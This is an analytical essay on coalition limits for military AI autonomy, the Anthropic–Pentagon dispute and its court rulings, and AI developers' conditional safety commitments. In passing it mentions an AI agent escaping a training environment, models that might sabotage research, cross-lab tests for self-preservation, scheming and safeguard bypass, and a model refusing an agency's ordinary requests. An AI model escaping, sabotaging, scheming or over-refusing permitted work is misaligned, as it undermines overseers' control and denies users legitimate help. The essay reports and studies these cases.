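Governments that kept their caveats secret may not want to disclose their tiers either. Hashes keep logs secret, but the protocol still requires each country to put its tiers and thresholds in the shared registry. A country that refuses could keep its rules on its own computers and answer each request with a yes or a no. But partners would gradually infer the rules from the answers, and the country's computers would have to be reachable for every request. C could also hide its true ceiling by declaring a stricter one, but the whole coalition would then have to follow it.

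An adversary could also exploit the rules, Global Security Review warns, by designing provocations that one ally's systems would respond to and another's would not. Yet the same article recommends that allies publish their authority profiles, together with a common procedure for halting any coalition system. These positions are compatible up to a point, because an adversary can learn secret rules by watching how systems respond, while allies who haven't seen the rules may be surprised at a critical moment. A joint cap also removes these differences within a formation, since every system follows the same limit.

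An opponent can still exploit the limit itself. If they know that the harbour system waits for a human, they can send drones faster than the officers can approve responses to them. Allies could reduce this risk by publishing which tiers they use but sharing the exact thresholds, such as distances and speeds, only with partners.

### When the most permissive partner acts alone

A strict cap may lead A to leave the coalition. Under the protocol, the cap limits only what the coalition does together, so A's own ceiling stays at 3. An engagement above the cap lacks the coalition's authorisation, but A can still fire its jammer under national authority.

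Setting a different ceiling for each type of action gives A less reason to leave. Geopolitical Monitor suggests that Australia, Britain and the United States could apply the strictest ceiling to lethal force while allowing more autonomy for purely defensive tasks, such as intercepting a torpedo. This is consistent with the strictest-member rule only if the cautious partner also allows autonomous interception. If C's ceiling of 1 covers defence as well, A must accept human approval, persuade C to make an exception or do without C's radar.

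But A may be able to avoid this choice by staying in the coalition, receiving the radar data, and switching its jammer to national control for the ten seconds in which a drone arrives. Signatures would not prevent this, because A controls the jammer. Afterwards, the linked logs could show that C passed a contact to A and that no coalition order followed before the jammer fired. C could then stop sending data, but it would have a claim against A over the first incident only if A had agreed, before the data started to flow, what it could do with the data.

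## Use restrictions between AI suppliers and their customers

Companies that sell AI models usually set limits in advance, as C should with its radar data in the harbour example. They use a use restriction, a contract term that forbids certain uses of the product. Models often reach their users through several other companies, so a supplier may add a flow-down clause, which requires the buyer to include the same term in its contracts with subcontractors or customers.

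Suppose the company that makes B's drone-classifying software requires a human to approve every use of force. B's own ceiling is 2, but because B accepted the restriction, its ceiling when using this software is min(2, 1) = 1. A also receives the software's output but hasn't agreed to the restriction. A flow-down clause would require B to bind A to the same term before connecting the systems. Without that clause, A may fire on the software's classifications without human approval, and the supplier can complain only to B.

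### Contract terms and technical limits

A contract term changes what a customer is allowed to do, but the supplier's ability to prevent a forbidden use depends on where the model runs and who controls it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has weaker protections.

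| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors the model to government work |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Usage policy | Customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | Customers agree to a shorter list |

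Once the Pentagon or one of its contractors has installed Claude Gov, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

Training is harder to classify. A refusal that Anthropic trained into a model needs no enforcement, but Anthropic can't change it remotely after delivery. The company has to train a new model and persuade the customer to install it.

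A purely contractual limit depends on the customer's good faith or its fear of the consequences. If a customer would gain 10 from a forbidden use and lose 50 if the supplier withdrew the product, it benefits on average from breaking the contract when the supplier detects fewer than one breach in five. A supplier that can't see any prompts would probably detect fewer than that. But governments have lawyers who treat signed terms as binding. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove restrictions that it could have ignored in secret, which suggests that its officials expected to honour them.

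### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

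In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every supplier by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into any contract for AI services.

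Anthropic defended its restriction on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for it, given how grave a mistake could be. It defended its restriction on surveillance by arguing that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an undisputed account in the court record, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the supply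 chain designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security even though compelling its supply would imply that national security depends on it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to pass the ban down to defence companies by writing it into all their current and future contracts.

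The Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
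| Who might sabotage or tamper with the system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk and that § 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied mainly on a loss of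 trust. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, and ruled only against the penalties that went beyond that choice.

The appeals court saw the same events as a failed contract negotiation. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found ample support for excluding Claude, because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model that had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. On free speech, the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon kept offering it business until the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

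Some of this evidence looks weaker in the California record. The refusals described there occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

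The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. Section 4713 covers anyone who may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, so its criticism of the ruling is partisan, but it gives page references for both opinions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic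 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

If Henderson's description of the majority's reading is right, the limits that protect best against misuse also expose a supplier most to exclusion. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can deny anybody the use of a product already delivered, which a supplier with a purely contractual limit can't do.

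The different wording of the two statutes doesn't fully explain why the rulings differ, because the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. One found retaliation, and the other found a dispute over a contract term. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

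Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Companies may go further to be safe. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. Doing so may be simpler than keeping military and civilian work apart.

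### A veto over the military

The first argument for the Pentagon is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If Congress permits a military operation, a software company shouldn't be able to forbid it through its terms of service. Thayer (2026) also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure what will work. A Pentagon official testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time when it needed an exception. Having to call during an engagement that lasts seconds would amount to a prohibition.

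Restrictions can also change. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer at the appeal hearing on the "very real prospect of new red lines". If every supplier kept its own list of restrictions, officers would have to track those lists as well as the national caveats that coalition staffs already track.

Anthropic could reply that a maker knows best where its product fails. An engine manufacturer, for example, can refuse to certify its engine for a helicopter without claiming authority over the air force. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing that a government that doesn't trust the model can stop buying it.

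The engine comparison fits the weapons restriction better than the surveillance restriction. Whether Claude can tell a tank from a tractor is a technical question, and Anthropic has special knowledge of the answer. But the Pentagon has its own evidence because it tests each model before approving it, and a restriction based on unreliability should end once the model becomes reliable. The surveillance restriction is based mostly on a judgment that the law is out of date. Anthropic is entitled to act on that judgment when it decides what to sell, but its expertise in AI gives it less authority on what the law should be.

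Hegseth also said that he had many other vendors to choose from. If so, Anthropic could withhold its own product but couldn't veto any operation.

### What the other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon found substitutes. By 1 May it had agreements with seven companies for classified work: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI. All seven accepted "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*. On 31 August Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

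OpenAI made its deal on the day of the ban and published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three red lines of its own: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
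| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Everything else | Most other restrictions dropped | All lawful purposes |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus a cloud service with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop, so the clause adds little to the limits the Pentagon already sets for itself. OpenAI argues that its contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, even if the government later loosens them. But in the published text, the only weapons rule with a date is the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers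 to "Department policy" without a date. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive in June, so the two sides could later disagree about which version applies.

OpenAI relies more on technology. It offers its models only through the cloud and says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. That argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a working data link, because a model on a distant server could choose the target and send the order. The limit would then depend on OpenAI's software detecting the use and on OpenAI being willing to block it. A company that could detect and block such use would have something close to the veto that Hegseth said no vendor would hold.

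An amendment OpenAI announced on 2 March is in one respect broader than Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance, because it covers deliberate tracking of Americans on any scale. It also addresses the purchase of data, a common way to obtain information without a warrant. OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. However, the amendment prohibits only intentional surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that a model might collect more than its user intended.

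So the suppliers' standard did not simply fall to that of the most permissive supplier. OpenAI's contract now largely follows the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, but it still limits surveillance, in different words. OpenAI also kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company.

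Having several suppliers still favours the buyer. If one model refuses a request, the Pentagon can send it to another, which resembles the "permit overrides" rule in access-control software. If each of seven suppliers' models independently refused a certain request 80% of the time, all seven would refuse it only about 21% of the time (0.8^7). The buyer can also ask for models that refuse less often. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

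### The price of keeping a restriction

Race models predict that suppliers loosen their rules to keep customers. Anthropic loosened most of its restrictions when its customer demanded it, but it kept two and lost the business as a result. Its refusal to drop those two counts against the prediction, at least for the restrictions a supplier cares about most.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the roughly $30 billion in annual revenue that The Next Web attributed to the company in May. A small firm that sold mainly to the military would have faced a much harder choice.

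The wider ban threatened Anthropic far more than the lost contract did. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A buyer with thousands of contractors can make it much more expensive for a supplier to keep a restriction by requiring all of them to drop the supplier too. The California judgment matters to other suppliers because, if it stands, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms under § 3252 risks losing military work but not its unrelated business with companies that also serve the military.

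Replacing Claude also took time, and Hegseth allowed six months for the transition. In April 2026, according to news reports cited in the California judgment, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. A supplier with an unusually capable product can apparently keep some government customers while another part of the government tries to exclude it.

### German parts in other countries' weapons

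Arms manufacturers faced the same problem earlier. Germany requires a licence to export weapons parts and can refuse one because of where the finished weapon will go. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The decision also delayed British and French weapons with German parts.

Some manufacturers and buyers responded by looking for "German-free" products. In early 2019 Airbus said it was redesigning the C295, a transport aircraft assembled in Spain, to remove the roughly 4% of its components that were German. In a paper that year for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, France's ambassador in Berlin, Anne-Marie Descôtes, warned that the label was becoming attractive to industry.

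In October 2019, France and Germany agreed that Germany would approve exports of French arms systems without delay if German parts made up less than 20% of the system's value, unless the sale would harm Germany's direct interests or national security. The same rule applies to French parts in German systems, and it excludes some sensitive items. In effect, each country gave up its stricter rule for systems to which it contributed little, and kept more of a say over the rest.

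The Eurofighter shows how much leverage a large contribution gives a supplier. Germany supplies about a third of the aircraft's components, and Britain couldn't replace them. German objections blocked a British sale of 48 Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia until January 2024, when the German government changed its position, saying that Saudi Arabia had helped protect Israel by shooting down missiles from Yemen. Because Germany's view of Saudi Arabia changed first, the case is weak evidence that competition weakened the restriction.

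Two differences make it harder for an AI supplier to hold out as Germany did. Redesigning an aircraft takes years, while the Pentagon planned to replace Claude in six months. A rule based on value would also understate the importance of most models. Software that chooses a weapon's targets might account for 2% of the system's cost, but it makes the decision that a use restriction is most likely to cover. Partners that want a threshold for small contributions would do better to base it on what each component does.

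### Civilian rules on changed uses

The EU's AI Act also attaches legal duties to use restrictions. Article 25 determines who is responsible when a product passes from one company to another. The company that develops a high-risk system is normally its "provider" and must, among other things, design it so that people can oversee it. But another company takes over these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

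Suppose an employer buys a general-purpose chatbot and adapts it to rank job applicants, a use that the Act classifies as high-risk. The employer becomes the provider, and the original developer must supply it with information and reasonable technical access, unless the developer clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A use restriction therefore frees the developer from this duty even if the employer ignores the restriction, and the employer must then meet the Act's requirements without the developer's documentation.

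Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A flow-down clause, by contrast, passes restrictions on to the system's users. Neither determines how much autonomy the system may have. A company can meet the Act's oversight requirement by having a person supervise the system with the ability to intervene, so a supplier that wants a person to approve every action still has to put that in its contract.

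American civilian procurement may move the other way. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, published a draft AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also make contractors responsible for the compliance of the developers whose models they resell, even if those developers had never signed a contract with the government.

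The draft goes further than the Pentagon's January instruction because it also covers the model's behavior. It would bar a system from refusing requests because of the developer's discretionary policies. When the commercial version of Claude refused some of the disease-control agency's prompts in 2025, Anthropic treated the refusals as a fault to fix with the customer. Under the draft, an agency might call the same refusals a breach of contract. Developers could avoid that by training a separate model for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but smaller companies may not sell enough to federal agencies to pay for one.

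## Safety commitments that depend on what other AI developers do

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business to rivals that accepted terms it had refused. Some developers prepare for such competitive pressure by making conditional commitments, safety promises whose content depends on what other developers do. Most of these commitments concern safeguards such as testing, monitoring and protection against theft. These safeguards also affect how much autonomy a developer can responsibly allow. For instance, a company that lets its models do research unsupervised (level 3) needs a way to detect whether a model is sabotaging the work.

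### Three kinds of condition

A developer can promise to meet strict safety standards if its competitors do. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, if every competitor with a very advanced model can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic would "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" and would delay its own models until it could. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), quotes a related statement from Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, in which the company expects the framework to reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This explains why Google DeepMind wants others to act, but doesn't specify what the company will do if they don't.

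A developer can also reserve the right to loosen its own safety requirements if other developers have weaker safeguards. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

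Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival, and so could a third developer with the same clause. If the rival then fell to 2, both could drop to 3, unless the check on overall risk stopped them. The others' safeguards would fall with those of the most permissive developer, but stay slightly above them.

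Under the third kind of condition, a marginal-risk approach, a developer counts only the risk it adds to what others already cause. Suppose five companies offer similar models, and access to any one of them gives attackers a 10% chance of carrying out a major biological attack in a given year. If attackers need only one model, access to all five still gives them a 10% chance. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, so each company's marginal risk is zero, even though the five together cause the whole 10%. This reasoning is weaker for accidents in a company's own laboratory, because those add to the total risk regardless of what rivals do.

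OpenAI's framework uses the concept of marginal risk, and Anthropic's policy permits arguments based on it under certain procedures. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain this in a published Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the decision. These procedures let outsiders see the argument, but several companies could still use the same argument to justify going ahead.

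### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, did not depend on what other developers did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that does not include this unilateral commitment.

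In its new policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that total risk depends on many developers, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

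The forecast assumes that rivals would not slow down in response to a pause. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, rivals sometimes do slow down, at least partly. The claim about safety research is harder for outsiders to test, and any developer that considers itself more careful than the others could make it.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. This criticism has force because competition was the pressure that a promise to pause had to withstand. If a company drops that promise when competition intensifies, its rivals have little reason to rely on its next one.

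Anthropic responds that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it may pause even when none of its conditional commitments applies, and under the policy, it "would strongly consider" doing so. The company would still make that decision when stopping would be most expensive, whereas the old promise was supposed to settle the matter in advance.

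Developers have since slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed a training delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. These cases show that a developer at the frontier can exercise some restraint on its own, but they don't refute Anthropic's forecast, because a temporary halt does less harm to a developer's competitive position than an open-ended one.

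### What Anthropic still promises

The remaining promises to delay apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
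| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No commitment to delay |

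The policy does not list the last situation, and none of its promises to delay covers it. Anthropic's forecast describes this same situation. The commitment that applies when a developer has a clear lead is consistent with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that is far ahead can stay strict without losing the race.

Anthropic's promise to match competitors applies only if all of them make a strong safety argument. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each independently had a 90% chance of making one, all four would succeed only 66% of the time (0.9^4). In the other 34% of cases, at least one would fall short, which would release Anthropic from the promise. Doubt about whether a competitor had succeeded would also release Anthropic, because the promise requires strong evidence about the others.

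A permissive rival can affect whether Anthropic delays a model, but this policy does not allow Anthropic to remove its basic protections in response. Anthropic plans to keep its existing defences against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, including software that blocks such requests. If its models become able to help design new weapons, it plans to apply equally strong protections to a wider range of uses.

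### When two developers promise to match each other

Suppose developers A and B each promise to match the other's safeguards. High safeguards require money and time, and they reduce the shared danger much more if both developers have them. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B has high safeguards | B has low safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has high safeguards | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A has low safeguards | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

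If both developers have high safeguards, neither gains by lowering them, since 3 is less than 4. If both have low safeguards, neither gains by raising them alone, since 0 is less than 2. Both outcomes are stable, and both fulfil the promises, because the developers' safeguards match in each case.

If they choose at the same time, A has to estimate the probability q that B will choose high safeguards. High safeguards give A an average of 4q, and low safeguards give it 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should choose high only if q is above two-thirds. Two developers that both prefer the safe outcome may still choose low safeguards because neither is confident enough that the other will choose high ones.

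The problem disappears if A moves first and B can see what A did. A expects B to match its choice, so it chooses high safeguards, which give it 4, over low safeguards, which give it 2. If both start with low safeguards and B takes a year to follow A's switch to high safeguards, A's payoff is 2 lower in that year and 2 higher in every later year.

Moving first doesn't help if B can't observe A's safeguards, and it helps less if B sometimes misjudges them. If B matches what it sees and mistakes high safeguards for low ones with probability m, going first with high safeguards gives A an average of 4(1 − m), which is more than 2 only if m is below one half. If each developer wrongly concludes in 5% of years that the other has become lax, the chance of at least one such mistake within five years is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. One mistake is enough to lower both developers' safeguards, because the mistaken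 developer reduces its own and the other then matches that real reduction. OpenAI's condition that it must first confirm that the risks have changed is useful because it guards against such mistakes.

This assumes that B wants to match A. If low safeguards were worth 5 to B instead of 3 when A is careful, B would do better by breaking its promise. A would know this and would not go first. The developers would then need an outside penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a shared customer.

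*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan for slowing AI development that begins with each leading company giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, but it has not made a similar unilateral promise to pause.

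### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Partners with a contract can make decisions together instead of only watching each other. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds products on its models. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. Such a board can enforce the more cautious partner's view only if neither partner can release a model without the board's approval.

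In June 2024 the New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. This version contained an early version of GPT-4, according to Kokotajlo. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

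Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that some small tests had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand. Microsoft also said that its first GPT-4 product, released in early 2023, had gone through a safety review.

The undisputed facts alone show that the arrangement was weak. Microsoft could run the model without OpenAI's help, so the requirement for board approval depended on Microsoft's staff remembering and following it. A digital signature system like the one proposed for military coalitions would have prevented the model from running for the public until both companies had signed. The companies also needed a common definition of a release, because a product team may regard a test on a small share of users in one country as an experiment, while a safety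 board may regard it as exposure to the public.

The case supports the claim that the more permissive partner sets the standard when it can act alone. But the tests were small, and we can't infer from a single lapse how often the board changed or delayed a release.

### Rivals that test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the usual safeguards on its models for the other's tests, which mostly used artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

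| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Flattery of users, help with misuse, self-preservation, sabotage | Obeying the right instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements, scheming |
| Better results | o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall | The Claude models were good at protecting confidential instructions |
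| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and weapons | The Claude models resisted some attempts to bypass safeguards less well than o3, and declined up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy |

The last result illustrates why one developer's safeguards are difficult to rank against another's. The Claude models declined many questions that they could have answered, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more false statements. A promise to match a rival's safeguards requires agreement on which behavior is better.

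The exercise gave each company better evidence about the other than a published policy could. But it covered models already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. The exercise also depended on goodwill. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

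The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, provides a more permanent channel. Under a March 2025 agreement, members can warn each other about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and newly discovered abilities that could do great harm. The forum also describes common tests, and developers that run the same test can compare their results. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the model has added 15 percentage points to the success rate.

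A warning that a rival's safeguard has failed can help a developer repair its own. But the warning doesn't require anyone to delay a release, and no forum member can veto another's model. The forum makes it easier for members to match each other's safety measures, but each member still decides which ones to match.

### A common limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding agreement among developers. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wanted "common limits" that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, argued for measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

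Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. As Constantin observed, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

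Limits on capability and limits on autonomy are different, but they support each other. If nobody can reliably monitor a model above a certain level of capability, a human's veto over it provides little protection.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model does this. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain figure. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

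Companies divide text into tokens differently, which distorts comparisons of their models' perplexity. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has a perplexity of 2, even though it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this is solvable because a third party could test every company on the same texts.

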